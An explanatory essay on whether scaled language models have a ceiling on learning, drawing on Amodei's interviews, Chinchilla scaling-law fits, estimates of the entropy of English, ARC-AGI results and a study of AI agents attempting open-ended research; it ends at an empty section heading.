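# Is there a ceiling to what scaled language models can learn, and can AI exceed human understanding?

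## What would a ceiling on learning be?

Language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are computer programs that predict text. Developers have improved them largely by scaling, which means training with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), data and computation together. A ceiling would be a level of performance or understanding that models cannot exceed with more scale or, in a stronger sense, by any method. Researchers disagree about whether such a ceiling exists and how it compares with what people can do.

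In November 2024, the podcast host Lex Fridman asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes Claude, whether there is a ceiling to what scaled models can learn. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei said that nobody knows, but that his strong instinct was that "there's no ceiling below the level of humans". Since people can understand the relevant patterns, he expected models to get at least that far as developers scale them up and find new ways to train them.

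He guessed that how far machines could surpass people would depend on the domain. Biology seemed to have a lot of room, because whole university departments study the immune system or metabolism, but each researcher understands only a small part and they struggle to combine what they know. He was less sure about materials in the physical world, or about settling conflicts between people, where the best possible performance may be close to what people already manage. He compared this with speech recognition, where a listener can make out a recording only as well as the sound allows. He also claimed that people will find out where the ceilings are only by building the systems.

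Amodei has a commercial interest in the answer, and he offered it as a guess. His guess also allows for new training methods. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that an age of scaling ran from about 2020 to 2025 and that another age of research follows it, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). Someone could accept that and still agree with Amodei that there is no ceiling below human level. But allowing for new methods makes the claim harder to test, because its defenders can answer any plateau by pointing to a method that nobody has tried yet.

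### How language models learn

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. To write, it picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Most current models use a transformer, which is a network of many layers of simple connected units. The parameters set the strengths of the connections.

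Training begins with pre-training. Developers run the model over trillions of tokens of text, and an algorithm keeps adjusting the parameters so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The result is a base model. The quantity that the algorithm lowers is the loss:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ p(token *i* | the tokens before it)

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss on a token is 0 bits if the model was certain of it, 1 bit if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 3 bits if the model gave it one eighth. *Why We Care About Understanding*, by the philosophers Queloz and Beckmann (2026), describes the average loss per token as a model's average surprise. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, called the irreducible loss, because earlier words do not always determine what follows,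 as when a text reports the result of a coin toss.

Developers then train the base model further, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward may come from people's ratings of the answers or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is correct. Researchers call the second method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, attributes a growing share of recent gains to this later training and to letting models work through intermediate steps before they answer. In February 2026, Amodei told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he still held the scaling hypothesis he had formed in 2017, and that reinforcement learning was now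 showing the kind of steady gains that pre-training had shown.

### Where a ceiling could sit

The most familiar worry is that models will run out of data. Amodei told Fridman that the internet might yield hundreds of trillions of words, but that much of this is repetitive or written only to attract search engines. He said a data shortage could limit models, but that he would bet against it. People also leave a lot out of what they write. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Tom Cunningham, 2023) uses a simple mathematical model in which a person records only some of her observations, and a machine that learns from her records does worse than she does, on average, on questions outside them. One way around the problem is to generate new data. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero surpassed human level at the board game Go by playing against itself, without learning from human games. The amount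 of text needed also depends on the learner, since people, as Amodei conceded to Patel, learn without seeing trillions of words.

A network's design, or architecture, might also keep it from using what the data contain. Amodei recalled cases in which models seemed to stop improving until someone fixed a numerical problem, and he acknowledged that a future slowdown might require a new architecture. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes a more formal case. It argues that models can effectively use far less text at a time than their nominal capacity, a defect of particular designs that engineers may be able to fix. It also argues that because no computer program can solve certain problems, every language model, whatever its size, must get some things wrong. A new architecture would not change that, but the proof does not show how often such errors occur on questions people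 actually ask, and the paper lists measuring this as future work.

The training objective may also limit what a model learns. A model trained only to predict human text scores best when it writes as people do, mistakes included, and gets no reward for being right where people are wrong. Cunningham contrasts this with self-play, where the program gets direct feedback on whether it has won. Many subjects have no such clear result. When Patel pressed him, Amodei said his one remaining long-run doubt was about tasks whose success is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel. He was still almost certain that the problem could be solved, saying that skills learned on checkable tasks already carry over to others.

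A ceiling might instead come from the task. Majumdar (2026) argues in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* that the input available for any task determines how much of the uncertainty about the right output can be removed, and that this sets a maximum reliability no model of any size can exceed. In other cases, human judgment defines the right answer. A sentence means roughly what readers take it to mean, as Cunningham points out, so a machine can be more consistent than a typical reader but can hardly be right if all readers disagree with it.

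If someone can write down the probabilities that govern a task, as with a fair coin, they can work out the ceiling before building a model. Nobody can do that for medicine or politics, so Amodei's caution that we can only find out by building seems right there.

Limits in the task apply to people too, so they cannot alone keep a machine below human level unless people have information that the machine lacks, as when a doctor examines a patient and the model reads only the notes. A ceiling below human level would therefore have to come from the data, the architecture, the objective or the information the model receives.

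Finally, the outside world can hold back even a very capable system. Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* gave several examples. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and experiments often have to run one after another. Particle physicists have many theories and too little data to choose between them, and Amodei doubted that far greater intelligence would help them much, except perhaps in building a bigger accelerator sooner. Clinical trials and laws slow the use of discoveries. A lack of experiments limits what anyone can learn and so puts a ceiling on understanding, whereas slow institutions only limit the use of what people have already learned. Amodei expected intelligence to find ways around many of these constraints over time, but not around physical laws.

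Progress can also stall for reasons other than a ceiling on learning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers it plausible that a shortage of data or energy will slow AI progress or bring it to a plateau by 2030. A stall caused by too little electricity would not show what a model could learn with more.

### What counts as understanding

We can test understanding by checking whether someone can predict, explain and act correctly in cases they have not met before. Queloz and Beckmann give the example of a novice driver who knows that she should pull over when the temperature gauge is in the red. A mechanic knows how the radiator, coolant and thermostat depend on one another, so she can work out which repair will help. On their account, this mental model lets her act competently in new situations. A good record alone is weaker evidence of understanding, because a student can do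 well in an exam by memorising the answers.

Some philosophers deny that passing such a test is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes the best-known objection, John Searle's argument that a program may make a computer appear to understand language without producing any real understanding. At the other extreme, Robert Brandom holds that understanding simply is practical mastery. The dispute matters less for the ceiling than it might seem, because a follower of Searle could agree that a machine diagnoses unfamiliar diseases better than every doctor and deny only that this is understanding.

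A more practical difficulty is that a language model's abilities can't safely be inferred from one another. In people, the abilities to explain, predict and diagnose tend to go together, so a teacher can infer one from another. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) draws on studies of models' internal workings to show that language models produce each answer through many parallel mechanisms of uneven quality. A model might explain a disease as well as a professor and still misdiagnose a patient. Testers who want to know whether a model has reached human level therefore have to check each ability separately.

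### What counts as superhuman

"Human level" is also ambiguous, since people differ. Cunningham distinguishes four strengths of "superhuman", each comparing the machine's mean squared error (the squared distance between its answer and the truth, averaged over the questions) with a different human benchmark.

Suppose the correct answer to each of two questions is 10. One person answers 10 and 16, another answers 16 and 10, and a machine answers 12 and 12. The machine is off by 2 both times, so its mean squared error is 4. Each person is right once and off by 6 once, so each has a mean squared error of (0 + 36)/2 = 18. The average of their answers is 13 on both questions, which has a mean squared error of 9.

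| Strength | The machine's error must be no greater than | Benchmark here | Machine's error of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | the average of the individual people's errors | 18 | passes |
| Medium | the error of the people's averaged answer | 9 | passes |
| Strong | the error of the best single person | 18 | passes |
| Super-strong | the error of the best human answer to each question | 0 | fails |

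The machine beats both people and their average, even though at least one of them already had the exact answer to each question. A machine can therefore outperform every individual without knowing anything that people didn't already know collectively.

Despite their names, the tests do not quite run from easiest to hardest. Cunningham notes that the medium and strong tests have no fixed order. In the example, the averaged answer is better than either person's. But if one person had answered 10 twice and the other 16 twice, the average would still have an error of 9 and the best person would have none. Even a machine that passes the super-strong test can fail the medium one. When two people answer 7 and 13 and the truth is 10, a machine that answers 11 is closer than either of them, but their average is exactly right.

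Cunningham argues that a model can use five mechanisms to pass some of these tests by imitating people. Showing that a real model has done so is harder, because many benchmarks treat human labels as the correct answers. If every human labeller missed a dog in a photograph and a model spots it, the benchmark counts the model's answer as an error.

Amodei's remarks about biology fit more than one of the four strengths. A system that matched the best immunologist on immune cells and the best biochemist on metabolism would outdo any single researcher across the field, and it might find connections that specialists miss because no one person knows all the relevant facts. On each separate question, though, it would only match the best human answer. His guess that there is "a lot of room at the top" could mean that machines will combine what different people already know, or that they will understand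 things about the body that nobody has understood. Evidence for either would not necessarily support the other.

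## Why think that no ceiling lies below human level?

Amodei's argument from what people already understand has several steps when written out in full.

1. People understand language, science and much else about the world.
2. They do so with their brains, which are physical systems that learn.
3. So at least one kind of physical system can learn these things.
4. Learning does not depend on living tissue, so a machine could learn them as well.
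5. Language models, given more scale and better training methods, can become such a machine.

The first three steps are hard to dispute. The fourth would fail if brains relied on some process that no computer can reproduce, but nobody has shown that they do.

The last step is much less certain. We know from the brain that some learner can reach human understanding, but not which other learners can. Similarly, people knew from birds that something heavier than air can fly, yet many early machines with flapping wings never left the ground.

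The argument also depends heavily on what "better training methods" means. If it covers anything that anyone might ever invent, the last step adds little to the fourth and implies almost nothing about scaling. If it means today's methods with more computation and modest improvements, the last step is a real claim about language models, but the example of the brain supports it less because people learn differently.

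### How people and models learn differently

People learn from far less data than models, which train on trillions of words. Someone who heard or read 30,000 words every day for 20 years would take in about 220 million words, and a trillion is more than 4,500 times that. This difference does not itself put a ceiling below human level, since a model that needs more data than a person may still reach that level. It would matter where the data run out before the model gets that far, for example with a disease that doctors have described only a dozen times.

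Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) point out in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* that human language, problem-solving and cooperation come from a long history of evolution and from each person's development. Language models have been through neither, and their training starts from random parameters. A defender of scaling can answer that evolution was itself a kind of trial and error, and that models need the extra trillions of words to make up for not having been through it. That seems plausible for whatever people have written down, but less clear for abilities that our ancestors acquired by moving around and handling things, which text describes only in part.

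Finally, people learn by acting. A toddler who pushes a cup off a table sees it fall, and can do it again to make sure. During pre-training, a model only sees records of what people did and noticed, and it can't test a guess. Reinforcement learning reduces this difference because the model learns from its own attempts. So the existence argument is stronger for models trained this way than for base models.

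### Why might larger models keep improving?

The existence argument does not explain why making a network bigger should help. Amodei offered Fridman an explanation, which he called "pure speculation". Some patterns in language are much more common than others. Words such as "the" are extremely common, followed by the basic order of nouns and verbs, the agreement between them, the structure of whole sentences and the way a theme runs through a paragraph. A tiny network learns only that a sentence needs a verb and a noun. A slightly larger one picks sensible verbs and nouns but can't write a coherent paragraph, and an even larger one can. Amodei supposed that still rarer patterns might include novel ideas.

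Amodei, who trained as a biophysicist, compared this to 1/f noise, a kind of electrical noise whose strength is inversely proportional to its frequency. Physicists find similar distributions in many processes that mix large and small fluctuations. He guessed that the patterns in language also thin out smoothly, with no gap where a growing network would find nothing more to learn.

As an illustration, with numbers that are not Amodei's (he gave none), suppose that the most common pattern has a frequency of 1, the next 1/2, the next 1/3 and so on, and that a model learns them in that order. The first 10 patterns have a combined frequency of about 2.9, the next 90 add about 2.3, and the next 900 add about 2.3. Progress therefore never stops, but each further gain of roughly the same size requires the model to learn about ten times as many patterns as the one before.

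If Amodei is right, his account would explain why models have improved so steadily. We still wouldn't know how far along the tail human understanding lies, or whether developers could afford to get there. His account also requires the training data to include enough examples of the rare patterns, because even a bigger network can't learn a pattern that is missing from its data.

### Predicted ceilings that fell

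Amodei's confidence came less from this theory than from experience. He first noticed the effect of scale in late 2014 while working on speech recognition at Baidu, a Chinese technology company. He made the networks bigger, gave them more data and trained them for longer, and they kept getting better. He thought this might be a quirk of speech recognition until 2017, when early results from OpenAI's GPT-1 convinced him that scaling would also work for language. In 2020 he and his colleagues measured similar trends for language, and work later that year extended them to images, video and mathematics.

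Amodei told Fridman that experts had predicted a limit at each stage. One argument, which he associated with the linguist Noam Chomsky, was that models could learn grammar but not meaning. Later, critics accepted that a model could write a sensible sentence but said it could not write a sensible paragraph. By 2024 they were saying that the data would run out, or that models could not reason. Each time, Amodei said, either further scaling solved the problem or researchers found a way around it.

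Amodei admitted that he had "nothing but inductive inference" to suggest that the next two years would resemble the previous ten. The inference is reasonable, but the sample isn't fair, because he was recalling predictions from memory, and someone whose career has gone well because critics were wrong is likely to remember those critics best. The record also mixes limits overcome by scaling, which support the view that scaling is enough, with limits overcome by new methods, which support only the broader claim that researchers will find some way forward.

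Rushing and Gomez-Lavin instead ask whether any result could prove the optimists wrong. They separate two versions of the scaling hypothesis. On the weak version, a model's error on unseen data falls along a predictable curve as developers spend more computation. A curve that went flat would refute this version. On the strong version, new abilities appear unexpectedly as the error falls. They argue that nothing could refute the strong version, because its defenders don't say in advance which abilities will appear or when. If an ability is missing, the defenders can always say that a larger model will have it.

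Much the same complaint applies to Amodei's appeal to new methods. The complaint is less serious if he commits to dates and tasks, and he partly did when he told Fridman that models would be above the highest professional level within a few years if the trends continued. That forecast could prove wrong, but its failure would count against his timing without refuting the claim that no ceiling exists.

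A score near zero is poor evidence of a ceiling, because a model can improve steadily while its score barely changes. Suppose a test asks for a ten-digit number and gives no partial credit. A model with an independent 50% chance of getting each digit right will get the whole number right about once in a thousand attempts. At 95% per digit, it will succeed about 60% of the time. As its accuracy per digit improves steadily, its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues, whose work Rushing and Gomez-Lavin discuss, found this kind of effect in the arithmetic of OpenAI's GPT models, and the apparent jump disappeared when they gave partial credit. A sudden rise in score is therefore also poor evidence that the underlying ability appeared suddenly.

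### Puzzles that people find easy

A better test of the existence argument is whether models can do tasks that ordinary people manage without special knowledge. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, designs such tests. In its ARC-AGI-2 test, the solver must work out a hidden rule from a few examples of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the foundation's contest, reports that between 2 and 10 members of the public tried each task, and at least two of them solved it without prior training. The best program in the 2025 contest scored 24%, at a cost of $0.20 per task, according to ARC Prize. The contest was for cheap programs, so the score doesn't show what the strongest models could do even at the time.

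*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a test that comes closer to learning by acting. It puts the solver into an unfamiliar turn-based game without instructions, and the solver must work out the goal and how the game works by trying things. Human testers as a group solved every game, though individual testers may not have solved them all.

Models at first did terribly. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, as ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. (The score also depends on how many actions the solver takes, so this is not simply the share of games that Astra finished.)

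Astra scored 99.9% when ARC Prize replaced the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game, with one called the Provider Adapter. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations. Even with its reasoning setting turned off, Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, well above its best result on the standard harness. OpenAI had reported a similar effect for an earlier model in July, in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*.

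Many news reports set Astra's 99.9% beside a score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the lower score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

It is harder to say which harness gives the fairer comparison with people. People remember their own reasoning from one move to the next, which is a reason to prefer the Provider Adapter. But ARC Prize thinks that a generally intelligent system should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions, and its human testers had no notepad. Astra still fell short of a perfect score on the standard harness, but its score on the Provider Adapter was nearly perfect.

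ARC Prize also compared the number of actions Astra and people took. It had tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level of each game, used the median number of actions among those who completed it as the human baseline. On the Provider Adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline represents a typical successful player, so the result doesn't show that Astra beat the best player on each level. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure because it thought a model might solve a game but would need far more exploration to do it, but the advantage lasted about six months.

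Astra's notes suggest that it managed this by recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves it planned next, in a shorthand it made up for each game. In a separate trial where it could run its own code, it wrote a program to get through a maze, added rules for combat and then modelled the paths of moving guards. It checked its predictions against what happened. This is at least a limited form of learning by acting, and it weakens the objection that language models can only absorb what people have written.

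The games are still much simpler than most of what people learn. Their rules are fixed, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and each game has a definite end. ARC Prize therefore declined to call Astra an artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. But Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as suggesting that people may look back on Astra as the model that achieved it.

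The rise from under 1% to 62.7% shows that the earlier scores were far below any ceiling. Scale alone may not explain the rise, because OpenAI may also have changed how it trained the model. The result fits Amodei's broad claim better than the narrow one.

### Research without a clear answer

Models have done less well where nobody can specify success in advance. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* with AI agents, which are models that can use tools and work through long tasks on their own. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents could not look up the findings. The papers' human authors then graded the answers as if they were reviewing for a leading conference.

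One question concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when data in tables have changed so much that a model's predictions may no longer be reliable. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and further credits for experiments. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments, and suggested hypotheses similar to those the human authors had started with. But the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

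The agents gave up on their best ideas too quickly. The one working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. The other tried a few signals inside the model that didn't work and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent, although neither paper met the agent's own standard for success.

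Each agent could ask a separate copy of the model to review its draft. Over 15 rounds of revision, these reviews never recommended acceptance, and they mentioned many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have reconsidered the whole approach.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if models are better at judging research than at doing it, developers could use those judgements as rewards in reinforcement learning. That would help with the hard-to-verify tasks that Amodei named as his remaining doubt. However, both papers in the experiment were bad, so we can't tell whether the AI reviewers recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper.

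Most of the people in this dispute have a professional stake in it. Brockman and Amodei help run companies that sell the models. ARC Prize designs tests of what models can't yet do, so its work depends on models still having such gaps. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin are calling for more interdisciplinary research of the kind they do. Kirgis and colleagues were introducing a new evaluation method, and their graders had already answered the same questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. None of this makes their findings wrong, and Kirgis and colleagues released the reviews and much of their other evidence so that others can check their work.

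Their study covered only two research questions. They repeated one with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw nearly all the same failures, but they did not test Astra. They also set a high standard. The human authors were specialists who had worked on their questions for months, and very few people could have written an acceptable paper in six days. The agents fell short of expert researchers, but they could still be well above the average person at the same task.

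Other evidence on AI research is mixed. Agents have beaten human experts at improving the training of small language models, where a program can measure the result. An AI system called Zochi produced a paper that a major language-technology conference accepted in 2025, although people helped to prepare the manuscript. Kirgis and colleagues give little weight to such acceptances, because developers can submit many papers and report only the successes, and because reviewing is erratic. The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same submissions and found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

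Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues also asked 12 of their collaborators, who study these systems for a living, what they expected. Ten correctly predicted that the agents would take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid. But most underestimated how well the agents would handle technical obstacles. Of the 11 who answered a question about this, 9 expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, and the agents overcame all but one of the obstacles they met.

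## Do the loss curves show a limit?

Tests such as ARC-AGI-3 measure particular skills, while the loss reflects how well a model predicts text in general. The loss falls so smoothly as developers scale models up that researchers can fit a formula to it. The best-known formula includes a minimum loss that scaling cannot lower. That minimum is the nearest thing to a measured ceiling on what language models can learn, although a limit on how well anyone can predict text is not necessarily a limit on understanding.

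### A formula with a floor

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, wanted to know how best to spend a fixed amount of computation. They trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which Hoffmann and colleagues expect to match the entropy of natural text, meaning its average unpredictability. A/N^α is the extra loss of a perfectly trained network with only N parameters. B/D^β is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. Both terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, so the total loss approaches E.

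The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. These losses use natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to design a larger model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. For a model of that size, the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Scaling could therefore reduce Chinchilla's loss by only about 0.25. With ten times more parameters and ten times more data, about 0.12 of that would remain. Computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so halving the remaining reducible loss takes about 100 times more computation. Another hundredfold increase would leave about 0.06. Under this formula, the loss keeps falling, but each gain is smaller and takes far more computation than the last.

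Nobody has observed the floor. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E by extending a curve well past their measurements, and the scale on their plot of the losses starts at 2.00. They also noticed a slight bend in the results at high levels of computation, which their formula leaves out. Part of E could also come from things that transformers of this kind would fail to learn at any size, because fitting a constant doesn't separate these from the unpredictability of text.

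In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) checked the estimate by recovering the results of 240 training runs from the colours of the dots in the published plot and refitting the same formula. Their value for E was 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. One of Hoffmann's co-authors confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early. The original paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset.

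| | Published fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| Floor (E) | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Loss above the floor at Chinchilla's size | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Loss above the floor with ten times more parameters and data | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Total loss at Chinchilla's size | 1.94 | 1.97 |

The two fits give nearly the same total loss for Chinchilla but different estimates of how much of it further scaling could remove. The formula is therefore much better at predicting the next model's loss than at showing where progress ends. The original values still appear in the literature, including in the 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models*.

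### How unpredictable is English?

People estimated the entropy of English long before there were language models, usually in bits per character, so we need to convert E to compare it with their results. The published value of E is about 2.4 bits per token and the refitted value is about 2.6. A token of English text averages four to five characters, so E is roughly 0.5 to 0.6 bits per character.

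In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon had a subject guess each symbol in a passage, either one of the 26 letters or a space, from the text before it. The subject kept guessing until he got it right. In one passage of 102 symbols, he was right on the first guess 79 times and needed more than five guesses only 8 times.

Shannon used a thought experiment to turn these guesses into an estimate of entropy. He imagined that the subject had an identical twin who always guessed in the same order. The twin could reconstruct the passage from only the number of guesses each symbol took, so those numbers contain all the information in the text. Most of the numbers are 1, so a short code can store them. The length of that code gives an upper limit on the entropy of the text, and Shannon derived a lower limit from the same numbers.

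In Shannon's experiment, a subject who could see the previous 100 letters guessed the next one on the first try in 80 of 100 cases. From such results Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit per letter, with lower and upper bounds of about 0.6 and 1.3 bits. If all 27 symbols (26 letters and the space) were equally likely and independent, the figure would be 4.76 bits. Mahoney, in *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, later used computer models of known entropy to see how such bounds relate to the true value, and concluded that English carries 1.1 bits per letter or less.

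Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, replaced guessing with betting. Their subjects divided their money among the 27 possible symbols, at odds of 27 for 1. A bettor who always put half their money on the right symbol would multiply their total by 13.5 each time, and the method would give an entropy of 1 bit per symbol. Betting is closer than guessing to what a language model does, because the share of the money on each symbol works as a probability.

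E falls at or just below the bottom of Shannon's range, but this does not show that models predict better than his subject did, because the two figures are for different kinds of text. Shannon's 100-letter experiment used a biography of Thomas Jefferson, reduced to letters and spaces, while Hoffmann and colleagues trained their models on a mixture of web pages, books, news and computer code. Shannon warned that his estimates became more erratic over longer passages and depended more on the type of text.

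### Is there one floor?

Shannon took his results to suggest that extra context stops helping after about 100 characters. Wolfgang Hilberg argued in 1990 that the same data fitted a different rule, in which uncertainty about the next character keeps falling in proportion to one over the square root of the context length. Under this rule, 100 times as much context would cut the uncertainty to a tenth, and with unlimited context it would fall to zero.

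In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026) tested this with four models, including one they trained. They measured each model's loss at each position in real text to see how much the preceding context helped. On a large collection of web pages, the loss was still falling at about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. The loss curves of three of the four models agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters. The loss fell much more slowly than Hilberg's rule would suggest from short texts, but the results are compatible with his idea that the uncertainty might eventually vanish.

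A model's loss gives only an upper limit on the entropy, so Scheibner and colleagues also looked for long-range structure without using a model. They counted how often each pair of characters occurs at a given distance and found weak but measurable correlations between characters thousands of places apart. These correlations suggest that the models were picking up real structure in the text, though they don't show that the loss will keep falling forever.

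The average loss fell partly because the models predicted a growing share of tokens with near certainty as they processed more of a document. This makes sense because someone halfway through a long article knows its subject, the names of the people in it and the writer's usual phrasing.

Poetry was harder to predict, and its curve seemed to level off. Shannon had also found that people guessed somewhat worse on poetry than on ordinary literary prose. But Scheibner and colleagues caution that the difference might come from how much of each kind of text the models had seen in training.

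All this makes it hard to treat E as a constant of nature. Hoffmann's formula has no term for context length, so at best it gives the floor for one mixture of text at one context length. When Hoffmann and colleagues trained models on computer code alone, the losses they plotted were no higher than 1.0, well below the floor of 1.69 they estimated for their main mixture. If longer contexts keep reducing uncertainty, developers can lower the floor by building models that use them well.

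Loss probably has a floor above zero for any text of ordinary length. Even under Hilberg's rule, the uncertainty approaches zero only as the text grows infinitely long, and a new document can always contain something that nobody could have worked out from its earlier pages.

### Why the loss falls so smoothly

The scaling formula describes the curves but does not explain them. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues derived the effect of more data from two measurable features of text (*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, 2026).

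The first feature is how quickly the correlation between tokens weakens with distance. For tokens n places apart, the correlation is roughly proportional to n^−β (this β is unrelated to Hoffmann's). A model can learn a correlation only if it stands out from random variation in the training data. With D tokens of data, that variation is proportional to D^−1/2. Setting the two equal gives the greatest distance over which the model can learn to use context:

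n* ∝ D^(1/(2β))

The second feature is how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the model can use more context. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that the gap between this uncertainty and its limit shrinks in proportion to n^−γ, where n is the context length. If the model quickly learns to use all the context within its reach, n*, we can replace n with n*, and the loss above the floor is proportional to D^(−γ/(2β)).

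They tested this on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by OpenAI's models, and measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88. The predicted exponent is 0.325/(2 × 0.88), or about 0.185. Ten times more data should then let a model use context about 3.7 times further back and reduce the loss above the floor by about 35%. On a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141, so ten times more data should reduce that loss by about 28%. When they trained models from scratch on increasing amounts of each collection, the losses fell at close to the predicted rates.

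The prediction depends partly on the models, because Cagnetta and colleagues had to use trained models to measure γ. Still, several architectures gave similar values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. Their account also somewhat supports Amodei's guess that the patterns in language thin out gradually.

The theory predicts how fast the loss approaches its limit, but not the limit itself. The tests covered only a few tens of tokens of usable context, or a few sentences, and Cagnetta and colleagues do not know whether the same mechanism operates in models trained on trillions of tokens.

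They suggest that the statistics of a dataset may set a fundamental limit on how well language models can do with a given amount of data. They also mention that a different architecture might get around this limit, since convolutional networks learned artificial data with a simple layered structure faster than the theory allows for transformers. Nobody knows whether any architecture could do the same on natural language.

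### Do the last fractions of a bit require reasoning?

Even if we knew exactly how far a model's loss was from the floor, we would still need to know what the model was missing. The writer Gwern gave an influential answer in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay about OpenAI's GPT-3. His "pretraining thesis" is that a model cannot predict human writing perfectly without understanding what it is about.

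He describes training as a series of increasingly difficult lessons, and his figures are only illustrative. A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits per character. Learning which letters are common brings this down to about 5, and learning to spell brings it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense. By then it has learned most of the easy patterns, so it can improve only by learning harder ones, such as what causes what or who knows a secret.

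These harder lessons barely affect the average loss. In Gwern's example, Janelle eats some ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that gives "he" and "she" equal odds loses one bit at that word, or about 0.014 bits per character over the 73-character sentence. Keeping track of whether someone in a story is alive or dead affects the average even less, because it so rarely changes the choice of words.

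Gwern concludes that the last bits are the "deepest", and that "nothing less than true understanding will suffice for ideal prediction". He compares them to the rare choices in which people mainly differ. Almost everyone can pick up a mug or walk downstairs, but one bad choice among millions can put someone in prison.

The thesis is most convincing as a claim about an ideal predictor. If a text contains a new logic puzzle followed by its solution, a system that always gives the solution a high probability must have some way of solving such puzzles. It is much less clear that an actual model will learn to do this. Gwern admitted the argument had always felt to him like "a magic trick". A model might need more text than exists, be far too small, or use all its capacity to memorise facts. GPT-3 persuaded him that these obstacles were less serious than he had feared, but he knew of nobody who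 had correctly predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

The thesis also needs a human benchmark to show when a model has caught up with people. Gwern estimated human performance at about 0.7 bits per character and thought GPT-3's error was still about twice a person's. He projected that matching people would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's computation, though he called the projection irresponsible. It used a 2020 formula that sets no floor on the loss.

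Gwern chose the figure of 0.7 by rounding older estimates down, because he believed that the studies behind them underrate people. No experiment produced the figure itself. The older estimates are mostly of the text's entropy, which is the loss of an ideal predictor, and a real person may do much worse. In a footnote, Gwern acknowledged that direct comparisons between people and models were scarce. One relied on a distant extrapolation, and he could find no source for another.

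There is another reason to doubt that a model understands as much as a person once its loss falls to the human figure of 0.7 bits per character. On the rough conversion used above, Chinchilla's loss is about 0.6 bits per character, yet the model got about a third of the questions wrong on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The comparison is loose because the loss and the human figure come from different texts.

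### People are bad at predicting tokens

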